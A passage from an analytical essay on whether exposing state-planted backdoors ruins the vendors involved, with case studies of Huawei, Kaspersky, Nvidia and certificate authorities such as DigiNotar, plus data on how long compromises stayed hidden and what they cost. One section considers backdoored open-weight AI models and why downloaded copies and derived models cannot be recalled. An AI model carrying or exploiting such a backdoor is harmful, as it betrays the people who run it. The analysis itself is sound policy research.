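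Many others stayed loyal because of price. Chinese state banks lent foreign phone companies the money to buy Chinese equipment. Sharma recounts that a Samsung executive told British lawmakers no profit-seeking company could match the terms. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of such credit. Western lenders would have asked Ethiopia to open its telecoms market, but ZTE did not. Ethiopia later decided it depended too much on ZTE and split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Huawei remains the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

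### Nights at the African Union

The African Union, an organisation of 55 states and a Huawei customer, had a more specific reason for concern. Its headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, is a $200 million complex that China built as a gift and that opened in January 2012. On 26 January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing several sources inside the institution, reported that the Union's computer staff had noticed a year earlier that network traffic peaked between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. The servers were sending the Union's internal data to Shanghai, and had apparently done so every night for five years. A later search found microphones in desks and walls.

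The Union had quietly replaced the servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure the new ones, but in public it denied everything. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of its commission, called the allegations false, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said he didn't think the Union did anything there that it would want to hide. China's ambassador called the report absurd. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute pointed out that July that Huawei had supplied much of the building's computing equipment. But Le Monde did not show that Huawei's products had sent the data, and the company denied that they had. Whoever had administered the servers could have set up a nightly transfer without any backdoor in the hardware.

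In May 2019 the African Union signed a three-year agreement with Huawei to cooperate on broadband, cloud computing, 5G and artificial intelligence. In December 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from security cameras at the Union's headquarters. Japanese investigators had alerted the Union, and an internal memo described what its technicians found. This time the hackers moved the footage during working hours, when the traffic would not stand out.

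If Le Monde's sources were right, the African Union found the leak itself and believed its evidence enough to replace the servers, yet it then deepened its relationship with Huawei, which had equipped the building. The argument that a suspected vendor becomes too risky to use does not explain that choice. The Union's leaders may have concluded that Huawei was not responsible, or that every great power spies on them and at least China pays for the building. They also had an interest in avoiding a quarrel with Africa's largest trading partner. A victim that depends on the suspect may help keep the case unproven, and the victim's denials then reassure everyone else.

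### Kaspersky

Antivirus software is unusually well placed for spying. It reads every file on a computer, sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis and receives new instructions several times a day. A search for documents marked "top secret" would look like an ordinary scan.

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find any Kaspersky products on their systems and start removing them within 90 days. It cited the danger that the Russian government, "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky", could exploit the software's access. The following month the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had obtained NSA files from an employee's home computer after identifying the files through Kaspersky's software. The New York Times added that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched the Russians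 search for American secrets using the company's software.

Kaspersky denied helping any government but confirmed that its software had detected NSA hacking tools on a home computer in 2014 and uploaded them, along with some classified documents, as part of its normal operation. It said that its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered staff to delete the files, and that the computer was also infected with malware from a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, so others could have stolen the files. By this account, the product did what its users had agreed to, whereas the newspapers described it as a tool of Russian intelligence, perhaps without the company's knowledge. The upload is consistent with both accounts, and intelligence services hold the evidence that might settle the matter.

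| Year | Kaspersky's worldwide revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $644 million | Last full year before the American directive |
| 2017 | $698 million | US agencies ordered to remove the software |
| 2018 | $726 million | First full year after the directive |
| 2019 | $685 million | |
| 2021 | $752 million | |
| 2022 | $752 million | Germany's cybersecurity agency advised users to switch after Russia invaded Ukraine |
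| 2023 | $721 million | |
| 2024 | $822 million | US banned all sales |

Kaspersky's North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and by about a quarter in 2018. The directive covered only federal agencies, so companies and households could still buy the software, although the electronics chain Best Buy stopped selling it a few days before the directive. The fall in sales is better evidence of reputational loss than anything in Huawei's accounts. American buyers had heard a plausible accusation and could switch to any of a dozen rival products in a few minutes, and many did. Growth in Russia, the Middle East and elsewhere more than made up for the North American decline.

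The US Commerce Department announced a full ban on Kaspersky's software in June 2024, citing Russia's legal power over the company and what the software could do. It did not publish an example of Kaspersky abusing its access. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September. It closed its American business, but its worldwide revenue rose by 14% that year to a record. In its last weeks in the American market, it used its update system to install another company's antivirus program, UltraAV, on customers' computers. It had told them by e-mail that UltraAV would take over their protection, but many were startled to find that Kaspersky's software had replaced itself.

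### Nvidia in China

In July 2025 China alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip had a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. This put Nvidia in a position like Huawei's, except that the accusation came from China rather than the United States. The Chinese regulator has published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weakened model to comply with American export rules. It sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the three months to April 2025, before Washington began to require a licence for them, and none to customers in China in the following three months. Washington had agreed to resume licences only in July, the same month as the accusation.

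Chinese officials then discouraged companies from ordering the chip. In September, they told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model as well, the Financial Times reported. H20 sales in the three months to October were about $50 million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

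Reuters reported in September that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite the pressure. Smugglers had also been bringing large numbers of banned models into China, and buyers would be unlikely to want hardware they thought an enemy could switch off. Chinese officials seem to have been flexible too. After President Trump allowed exports of the much more powerful H200 in December 2025, Beijing at first held up deliveries and then, according to Reuters, approved a first batch of several hundred thousand in January 2026. Letting the country's leading AI companies install these chips would have been odd if the regulator believed that Nvidia's chips contained an American kill switch. A wish to build up Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei better explains the stopping and starting.

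Nvidia could absorb the loss. Its total revenue grew by about 65% to $216 billion in the year to January 2026, because American companies were buying every chip it could make.

### What an accused vendor still has to lose

A vendor already shut out of a market has little left to lose there if a real backdoor is found. Before the British ban, a proven backdoor would have endangered Huawei's UK business, worth £1.26 billion a year. By 2024, it could have cost Huawei at most £188 million. Suspicion had already cost the company 85% of that business, without anyone having to show that it had done anything wrong. A company has less reason to stay honest if it expects the same treatment either way.

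A ban also removes much of what a spy could gain, since equipment can't be used to spy on a network once it has been removed. But a vendor can lose its future sales before it loses its access. British phone companies may keep running Huawei 5G equipment until the end of 2027, even though Huawei can't sell them newer models to replace it. For a few weeks in 2024, Kaspersky likewise had control over its customers' computers and no future sales to protect. It used that control to install a competitor's antivirus, but it could have installed something much worse.

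Huawei still has a lot to lose elsewhere. It earned about 249 billion yuan, or $36 billion, outside China in 2025, much of it in countries that know about the accusations and allow its equipment anyway. Proof that the accusations are true would take away their governments' easiest justification, which is that nobody has ever found anything. In July 2024, Germany agreed with its phone companies that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In the far larger radio networks, they have to replace only the management software, and they have until 2029 to do it. Germany would find that agreement hard to defend after a confirmed discovery.

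Even so, this probably would not ruin Huawei. Losing every customer outside China would cost it about 28% of its revenue, nearly the same share as it lost in 2021. It took about four years to nearly recover from that loss, partly by developing its own chips. Lost trust might take longer to rebuild than a phone business. But if the African Union is any guide, Huawei would probably keep some foreign customers, and its Chinese customers would have little reason to punish it for spying on foreigners. Kaspersky and Nvidia have less protection. Kaspersky depends on foreign buyers who can switch easily, and Nvidia sells to governments and companies around the world that would not want Washington to be able to turn off their data centres.

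Sharma argues that the Chinese state's power in telecoms came from being the supplier that other countries had to return to, which gave it influence over technical standards and networks too embedded to remove. On that view, a backdoor would put the state's own dependable source of influence at risk to gain some intelligence. A spy agency might still think it worthwhile if it wanted one particular secret and did not have to answer for Huawei's exports.

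## When did exposure destroy a vendor?

The best evidence for the too-risky argument comes from certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, went bankrupt about three weeks after the public learned that an intruder had used its systems to issue false certificates. Browser makers later stopped accepting new certificates from three other authorities, WoSign, StartCom and TrustCor.

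When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site sends it a certificate, a small file containing the site's name and a public key. An authority has signed the file with a secret key, and the browser checks the signature against a built-in list of authorities. If the signer is not on the list, the browser warns the user. Each browser maker decides which authorities to list. Authorities must apply, pass regular audits and follow common rules, but a browser maker can still remove them. Google wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2023) that it adds and removes authorities "as it deems appropriate for user safety". In 2011 a browser would accept about 600 authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Any of them could certify any website, so one careless authority put all web users at risk.

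### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a joint venture of Dutch notaries and issued certificates for the Dutch government and private customers. VASCO, an American security company, bought it for €10 million in January 2011, according to *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.* (Lamandé, 2011).

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the intrusion. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and by 1 July had reached its certificate-issuing servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the logs, so there may have been more. ENISA notes that DigiNotar had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software, although an independent auditor inspected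 it every year.

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test and it flagged certificates missing from the office records. The company cancelled the false certificates it could find but missed one for google.com. It hired a security firm but did not warn browser makers. In the view of Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, DigiNotar had never intended to disclose the break-in.

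In August somebody used the Google certificate against people in Iran. Redirecting Gmail users to a fake Google site would normally set off a browser warning, but the false certificate made the connection look secure, so the attacker could collect passwords and read e-mail. Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server had logged these checks for the false certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make such checks.

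On 28 August an Iranian user reported on a Google help forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Gmail. Google had programmed Chrome to accept only specific certificate authorities for Google's own websites, and DigiNotar was not one of them. The attack might have lasted much longer if the attackers had impersonated a company that did not make a browser.

Browser makers responded within days by rejecting every certificate from DigiNotar. *Certificates and "authorities"* (Edge, 2011) called this unprecedented. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave three reasons in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011): the company had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first spared the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for government websites, but an audit then found that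 those were unsafe too. On 3 September the government publicly withdrew its trust and took over the running of the company. A court in Haarlem declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

The investigators traced the intruder to Iran, partly through an internet address that the intruder once forgot to disguise. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker who claimed responsibility gave the 1995 Srebrenica massacre as a motive and blamed the Dutch government for it. A government would have much more use for the e-mail of 300,000 Iranians than a lone hacker, but nobody has publicly proved that Iran's government directed the attack. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had probably redirected people by feeding false entries to the servers that translate website names into addresses, which does not require control of Iran's networks.

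DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, survived easily. It expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million, not counting possible legal claims (VASCO, 2011). Revenue from the rest of its business rose by 56% in 2011 to $168.1 million, according to Finextra's *Vasco posts Q4 net income rise*. Whoever attacked DigiNotar lost even less from the bankruptcy, because browser makers had already closed off the access the attack provided.

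### WoSign and StartCom

WoSign was a Chinese certificate authority, and its offence was mostly cheating on a technical deadline. Before signing a certificate, an authority condenses it into a short summary. SHA-1, an old method of doing this, had become unsafe, so browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates dated 2016 or later. But authorities write the dates themselves, so one could keep serving customers whose old equipment could only use SHA-1 by putting a 2015 date on a new certificate.

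Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* shows how outsiders proved that WoSign had backdated certificates. They found 62 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, at times spread around the clock. WoSign's staff otherwise issued this type of certificate during Chinese office hours, with a dip at lunchtime. Six of the certificates also contained timestamps from independent public logs, and these were 10 to 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written. WoSign at first blamed delays and a bug, but later admitted that it had backdated 64 certificates, some intentionally.

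WoSign had also secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, in November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. WoSign and StartCom denied it. But StartCom's certificates had begun to show the same odd serial number pattern as WoSign's, and its quiet days had moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. StartCom had also backdated certificates for Tyro, an Australian payments company.

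The most alarming finding was that WoSign had issued a certificate for a domain of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without GitHub's permission. A spy could use such a certificate to impersonate the site. GitHub reported the certificate to Google on 17 August 2016, which started the investigation, according to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016). But WoSign's checks were so poor that applicants could add domains they did not control. Neither Google nor Mozilla claimed that anyone had used WoSign's certificates for spying or that the Chinese government was involved.

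The browser makers decided that autumn to reject any certificate from either company dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) attributes the decision to the "levels of deception" involved. WoSign had proposed issuing certificates only for the Chinese market. Huawei could fall back on its Chinese customers when other countries shut it out, but Mozilla refused WoSign that option because Mozilla's users in China needed trustworthy authorities as much as anyone else.

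Older certificates kept working for a while to give websites time to switch. StartCom hired auditors and applied for readmission, but did not persuade browser makers. Its chairman announced in *Termination of the certificates business of Startcom* (Tan, 2017) that the company would stop issuing certificates on 1 January 2018. WoSign changed its name to WoTrus and survived by selling certificates under the authority of other companies.

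### TrustCor

Browser makers removed TrustCor in 2022 without any evidence that it had issued a false certificate. Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, had noticed that TrustCor shared owners and officers with Measurement Systems, a company that paid app developers to include code that secretly collected users' data. *An Untrustworthy TLS Certificate in Browsers* (Schneier, 2022) quotes press reports that people had downloaded apps with this code more than 60 million times, including 10 million downloads of Muslim prayer apps. Company records also linked Measurement Systems to Packet Forensics, an American firm that sold interception technology to government agencies.

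In *Concerns about Trustcor*, his message to Mozilla's public forum, Reardon acknowledged that the links might be coincidences. TrustCor's answers confirmed some of the links. Mozilla concluded that the two companies had shared officers until at least 2021 and that a test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted-mail app, had contained Measurement Systems' spyware. It also noted that MsgSafe sent messages to TrustCor's servers in readable form, although TrustCor advertised that only the sender and recipient could read them. But Mozilla found "no evidence" that TrustCor had misused its power to issue certificates, and it made no finding that any government had directed the company.

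Mozilla still thought it unacceptable for a certificate authority to be so close to a distributor of spyware. It rejected TrustCor certificates issued after 30 November 2022, and Microsoft set its cutoff at 1 November, according to gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers* (2022). Google announced on 15 December, about five weeks after Reardon's message, that it would also distrust TrustCor.

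The browser makers did not need to prove guilt in any of these cases. DigiNotar was the victim of a crime, WoSign broke rules and lied about it, and TrustCor had suspect business ties. The browser makers removed all three because keeping them had become too risky. A cautious gatekeeper can therefore act against a vendor long before investigators trace a backdoor to it.

### Why these vendors fell

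Access Now, a digital-rights group, writes in *Weakest Link in the Chain* that certificate authorities in theory police themselves because they would lose business if they were careless. It adds that other hacked authorities have not always collapsed as DigiNotar did.

Comodo is the best comparison with DigiNotar. In March 2011 an intruder obtained false certificates through this much larger authority, and later left the same digital signature in a script on one of DigiNotar's servers. Comodo caught the false certificates quickly and told the browser makers, who blocked only those certificates. By February 2015 it had become the world's largest authority, according to Comodo (2015). Its honesty and its size probably both helped. ENISA put its market share at about a quarter and suggested that authorities this big might be "too large to fail", because removing one would disrupt websites worldwide.

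Symantec, another large vendor, did lose its place after a series of incidents, but more gradually. Böck's *Symantec Sells Certificate Business to DigiCert* reports that in 2017 Google softened its original plan and allowed a longer transition. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, for about $950 million and a minority stake in the buyer.

These comparisons suggest that a gatekeeper's decision matters more than the anger of customers:

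| Vendor | Could a gatekeeper cut it off? | Could customers switch easily? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Yes, and browser makers did so at once | Mostly | Bankrupt within a month |
| Comodo | Yes, but browser makers chose not to | Individually, but not all at once | Became the largest authority |
| Symantec | Yes, over a long transition | Yes, given time | Sold the business |
| Crypto AG's successor | Yes, Switzerland suspended its export licence | No | Dismissed nearly all its staff |
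| Kaspersky in the US | Only for federal agencies until 2024 | Yes | North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018 |
| SolarWinds | Not for most customers | No | Kept most of its customers |

DigiNotar's customers had little reason to leave voluntarily. As long as browsers accepted DigiNotar, an attacker could use it to impersonate any website, including those that bought their certificates elsewhere, so a bank that switched to a better authority was no safer. Customers had to switch because browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which made its certificates useless. This is not quite the mass departure that the too-risky argument predicts.

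Most websites could also switch easily, because one authority's certificate works as well as another's. Even DigiNotar's certificates stayed in use longer where switching was harder. The Dutch tax administration kept using some of them, with extra precautions, after November 2011, when the company was already bankrupt.

The evidence against DigiNotar was also unusually good. Only someone with access to an authority's secret key can produce its signature, and anyone can check that signature in seconds. A false certificate therefore proves that the authority either issued it or lost control of its systems. DigiNotar could not deny that the Google certificate came from its servers, whereas RSA could argue for years about what it had known.

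Finally, a certificate is useless if browsers do not trust the company that signed it. But customers could still use SolarWinds' software to monitor their networks and M.E.Doc to file their tax returns after the attacks, so they had something to lose by leaving, even if they no longer trusted the vendor.

### Would a model maker fall the same way?

Model hubs, the websites where people download open-weight models, are the nearest equivalent to browser makers. The largest, Hugging Face, could delete a backdoored model and ban its maker. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. But copies remained available elsewhere, and a Chinese model maker could also distribute its models through ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. Hugging Face lets almost anyone upload a model without an audit, so being hosted there means much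 less than being on a browser's list.

Cloud companies have more control over their own customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Chinese open-weight models on their servers and could withdraw one within hours. For customers who use a model only this way, withdrawal would work much like removal from a browser. The maker might lose little money, though. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets other companies host it for free, so if they stopped, DeepSeek would lose influence but hardly any direct income. DigiNotar, by contrast, could not sell certificates to public websites at all without the browser makers' approval.

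Nobody can recall the copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded. A browser update made DigiNotar's false certificates useless, but the programs that run AI models do not have to consult a central list of banned ones. A program could compare a model's digital fingerprint with such a list, but even compressing the model would change its fingerprint. Models derived from a banned one would be harder still to block. In January 2025 DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. If somebody found a backdoor in one of those older models, users of DeepSeek's versions might not realise that they needed to check theirs. A state could therefore go on exploiting a backdoor after its exposure, so it would lose less from being exposed.

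Easy switching is the condition that open-weight models come closest to meeting. Many hosts accept requests in the same format, so a company that uses a model for simple tasks can often replace it by changing a line or two of code. A company that has trained its own version or tested the model for months would need longer to switch. Models differ in quality and price far more than certificates do, and a customer avoiding every Chinese model might have to pay more or accept a weaker one.

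It is much less certain that outsiders could find evidence about a model as conclusive as a signed certificate. A distrusted model would also still be useful. A hospital might stop using it to write software but keep using it to translate leaflets, where a nurse can check the result. Exposure could badly damage a model maker's paid services, especially if the large cloud companies acted together, but it is unlikely to stop people using the models as quickly as browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates.

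## How long did compromises stay hidden, and how large were the losses?

Nine of the compromises have dates reliable enough to compare. A compromise counts as confirmed when a government, the vendor or an intelligence service's own documents established that a state had a role in it.

| Case | Kind of vendor | Began | First public evidence | Confirmation | Time hidden | Who exposed it | Main loss |
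|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Owned | 1970 | December 1995 | February 2020 | 25 years | Former employees and leaked minutes | Successor lost its export licence and dismissed 83 of 85 staff |
| Anom | Owned | 2018 | June 2021 | June 2021 | 3 years | The FBI, its owner | None the FBI cared about |
| RSA (Dual EC) | Complicit, though it denies this | 2004 | August 2007 | September 2013 | 3 years | Outside researchers | Growth slowed to 5% in 2014 |
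| Cisco | Unwitting | By June 2010 | May 2014 | May 2014 | 4 years or more | Leak | No clear loss after the disclosure |
| Gemalto | Unwitting | 2010–11 | February 2015 | February 2015 | 4 to 5 years | Leak | Shares fell several percent |
| DigiNotar | Unwitting | June 2011 | August 2011 | None | 10 weeks | A Gmail user in Iran | Bankruptcy |
| Juniper | Unwitting | 2012 | December 2015 | None | 3 years | Juniper itself | Security sales fell by about a quarter |
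| M.E.Doc | Unwitting | April 2017 | June 2017 | February 2018 | 10 weeks | Security companies and police, after the attack | Ukraine's tax service stopped using it |
| SolarWinds | Unwitting | March 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 | 9 months | FireEye, a customer | Renewal rate fell by about 4 points |

Compromises stayed hidden for a median of about three years, with a range of ten weeks to 25 years. For the six unwitting vendors, the median was about two years and the longest was between four and five years. For the two owned vendors, the compromises stayed hidden for three and 25 years. RSA is the only complicit vendor with usable dates. With so few cases, the differences between kinds of vendor could easily be due to chance.

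Some of the dates are a matter of judgement. Crypto AG's hidden period starts here when the CIA and the BND bought the company, but it would be 44 years if it started with Hagelin's informal deal in 1951. Dual EC's ends with the Microsoft researchers' talk in 2007, but it would be nine years if it ended with the Snowden documents in 2013. Anom's three years don't measure how long detection takes, because the FBI chose when to expose it. Changing any one of these dates, or dropping Anom, leaves the median at about three years.

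Omnisec, the Philips machine for Türkiye and Hezbollah's pagers are left out because they lack firm dates. Lotus is left out because it announced its arrangement with the NSA, and Huawei, Kaspersky, Nvidia and Supermicro because nobody has proved a compromise. The closest thing to a dated case among the accused vendors is the African Union's headquarters. If Le Monde's sources were right, data flowed to Shanghai for five years before the Union's staff noticed, and the public learned of it a year later.

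How long a compromise stayed hidden seems to depend more on what the intruders did with their access than on the kind of vendor. The attackers behind the SolarWinds, M.E.Doc and DigiNotar compromises respectively broke into networks, wiped computers and impersonated Google. Victims could notice the traces these attacks left, and none of the three compromises stayed hidden for a year. The weaknesses at Crypto AG, RSA, Gemalto and Juniper let a spy read messages without touching the target's equipment, and they lasted three years or more. Cisco's altered routers did sit inside the targets' networks, but the NSA had tampered only with selected ones.

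Dual EC was the only one of the nine cases in which outsiders first exposed a weakness by studying a product that had given no sign of trouble. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that independent experts will find a backdoor by inspection.

### Compromises nobody has found

The true times are almost certainly longer, because a compromise can enter the table only once somebody has exposed it. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure comes at a steady rate and that half of all backdoors come to light within ten years. The share still hidden after t years is then 2^(−t/10). Of the backdoors planted exactly ten years ago, half would still be secret today. The median time hidden for the exposed half is the point at which a quarter of all the backdoors had come to light:

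1 − 2^(−t/10) = 0.25, so t ≈ 4.2 years

A researcher who could see only the exposed backdoors would report a median of about four years, when the true median is ten.

The same effect can make detection seem to improve over time. All three compromises in the table that began after 2015 were exposed within about three years, but a backdoor planted in 2017 that stayed hidden as long as Crypto AG's would not be exposed until 2042.

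Ordinary programming mistakes give a rough idea of how long flaws last when nobody is trying to hide them, and a skilled intelligence service should be able to keep a deliberate flaw hidden for at least as long. GitHub, the code-sharing site, estimated in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, though its method probably overstates the time. The report also cites an estimate of five years from RAND, a research institute, for flaws known only to hackers who can exploit them.

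Malicious code can also surface much faster. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined malicious packages in public libraries of code that programmers build into their own software. The packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, but one package went unreported for 1,216. More people have a chance to notice code that steals from everyone who installs it than a backdoor meant for a few chosen targets.

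The choice of cases also biases the estimate of losses. Journalists and researchers write more about a vendor that collapsed, such as DigiNotar, than about one whose customers barely reacted, and publicity may add to the damage. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found that share prices fell further when outlets such as the Financial Times and CNN covered an attack. So the typical exposed vendor probably loses less than these nine did. Since most of the nine lost little, correcting for this bias would weaken the too-risky argument further. But the sample would also miss a small vendor that closed quietly after an exposure, and including such cases would raise the average loss.

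A company that refused to help an intelligence service because it feared ruin has no compromise to expose, so it can't appear in the table. The complicit vendors in the table may have had the least to lose, perhaps because their customers could not easily leave or because they sold many other products, as RSA did. Their small losses do not show that the companies that refused were wrong to worry. States chose which unwitting vendors to compromise, and a product embedded in thousands of networks is both a good target and hard to replace.

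### A check against a larger list

Herr, Lee and colleagues (2020) compiled a much larger list in *Breaking Trust*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It covers 115 incidents drawn from ten years of public reports. Of these, 82 were attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the code, tools and updates that software depends on before it reaches the user, and 33 were disclosures of weaknesses that attackers could have used. The Atlantic Council's *Software Supply Chain Security* (2023) extends the list to 168 attacks and 82 disclosures.

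States carried out at least 27 of the original 82 attacks, or about a third. In an update, Herr, Loomis and colleagues (2021) counted at least 32 state attacks out of 117. These are minimums because investigators never identified the culprit in some attacks. The list also leaves out attacks that victims kept private, and Herr and colleagues warn that it under-represents the Global South, which gets less attention from security companies.

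Consistent with the nine cases, states in the larger list were more likely than other attackers to hijack software updates, as Russia did with SolarWinds and M.E.Doc. Attackers who slipped malicious code into open-source projects were usually criminals, and defenders generally found the code quickly. How quickly defenders find malicious packages is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would detect a compromise by a state.

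The two samples differ in which states appear most often, and neither shows how often each country really carries out such compromises. The United States was involved in five of the nine cases: Crypto AG, Anom, Dual EC, Cisco and Gemalto. In *Breaking Trust*, Russia and China are by far the most frequent attackers, although the summary that Schneier quotes also names the United States. The difference probably reflects how each kind of operation becomes public. Security companies detect intrusions into their clients' networks and publish reports on them, and cases from those reports make up much of the larger sample. Three of the five American operations became public through leaks instead.

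The larger list can't be used to check the median time hidden or the losses. It classifies incidents by date, scale, culprit, type of code and method of attack, but not by what happened to the vendor's sales. Such data often lack starting dates. Another public list of supply-chain attacks, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, sorts entries by report date because, according to its notes, no other sortable field is always filled in.

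### What share prices suggest

Economists have studied reputational damage in much larger samples by looking at share prices. In an event study, they take the day on which bad news about a company came out and compare its shares with what the wider market would have led investors to expect:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the return on the company's shares that day and Rₘ is the return on the market. The researchers estimate α and β from the months before the news, then add up the abnormal returns over a few days. To isolate the reputational part, they subtract fines, compensation and other direct costs from the fall in the company's value. The remainder includes lost customers, more expensive loans, warier suppliers and anything else that investors now fear.

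The largest losses follow accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, tracked 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Those with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value over the days when news of the case came out. About a quarter of that loss came from investors correcting for the false accounts, and 9% came from expected legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two thirds, or roughly 25% of the company's value, to lost reputation. About a third of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the study.

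Exposed backdoors may not cost vendors this much, so these figures give the too-risky argument only limited support. Accounting fraud deceives investors, whose trades set the share price, and leaves them unsure whether any of the company's figures are true, whereas a backdoor deceives users and may leave the accounts accurate. Karpoff and colleagues also note that they could study only companies that were caught, so their figures measure the cost of exposure but not its likelihood.

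Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that the size of the loss depends on who was harmed. Until about 2011, British financial regulators normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the offence and the fine together. The researchers could therefore measure the share price reaction to a single announcement instead of adding up movements over years of rumours, charges and settlements. From 341 announcements, they kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked and did not coincide with anything else that could have moved the shares.

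| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Most common offence | Selling people unsuitable financial products | Failing to report transactions properly |
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of company value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational effect | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Neither gain in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Fines were larger relative to the company's value when the victims were third parties, so the size of the fine can't explain the difference. Investors seem to have expected a bank's customers to pay less for its services if it cheats them, but not to mind much if it files faulty reports or fails to detect money laundering by others.

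Research on cyberattacks has found a similar pattern, with smaller numbers. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that shares fell by a significant 1.09% over three days when attackers obtained personal financial information, such as card numbers. When attackers took other personal data, shares fell by 0.23%, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups was not significant over so short a period. Sales growth at companies that lost financial data fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to similar companies that were not attacked, mostly at large firms and retailers.

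This is one of the few large-sample estimates of lost business rather than lost share value, and it is modest. Kamiya and colleagues also report that 75 attacks reduced the targets' market value by a total of $104 billion, with direct costs accounting for only about 1% of that. But they chose those 75 because the shares had fallen, so the total is a poor guide to losses from the average attack. Shares of other companies in the same industry also fell, by 0.37% over three days. If investors think a company's rivals are vulnerable too, its customers may see less point in switching.

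More recent studies disagree about whether the average cyberattack has any measurable effect:

- Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali examined 776 incidents at American companies from 2012 to 2022. The average company lost $309 million in value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Companies lost more after a first attack than after later ones.
- Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined 167 incidents from the same years and found an average fall of 0.7% to 0.9%. The effect stopped being significant once they allowed for two things: attacked companies are often similar firms whose shares move together, and shares swing more than usual around an attack. Breaches that exposed data still stood out, at about −1.3%.
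- Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, used 54 official reports that companies had filed with the SEC. Shares fell by 3.07% on average over about a week. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Block did not subtract the movement of the wider market, so some of this may have nothing to do with the incidents.

Long-term estimates vary even more. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a study in which companies lost 15% to 18% in the year after disclosing a breach, while Maréchal and colleagues cite one that found 3.5%. Neither figure is very reliable, because too many other things happen to a company in a year.

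Contrary to the too-risky argument, *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021) found that the "reputational intangible capital" of 45 companies, an estimate of what a good name is worth, rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach. Only the largest breaches reduced it, by 5% to 9%. Attackers choose successful companies, as Kamiya and colleagues found, and those companies' continued growth is a likelier explanation for the rise than the breaches themselves.

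None of these studies is about backdoors, and the shares of SolarWinds and Supermicro fell far more than the average falls in the studies. Investors may think that a compromised product is much worse for a company than a stolen customer list. But *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that an event study measures the cost the market expects from an incident, not the actual cost. SolarWinds kept most of its customers, and Supermicro's sales grew. The method also works only for listed companies, so it cannot measure the losses of Huawei, Kaspersky or the family that owned M.E.Doc.

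### Whose customers were harmed?

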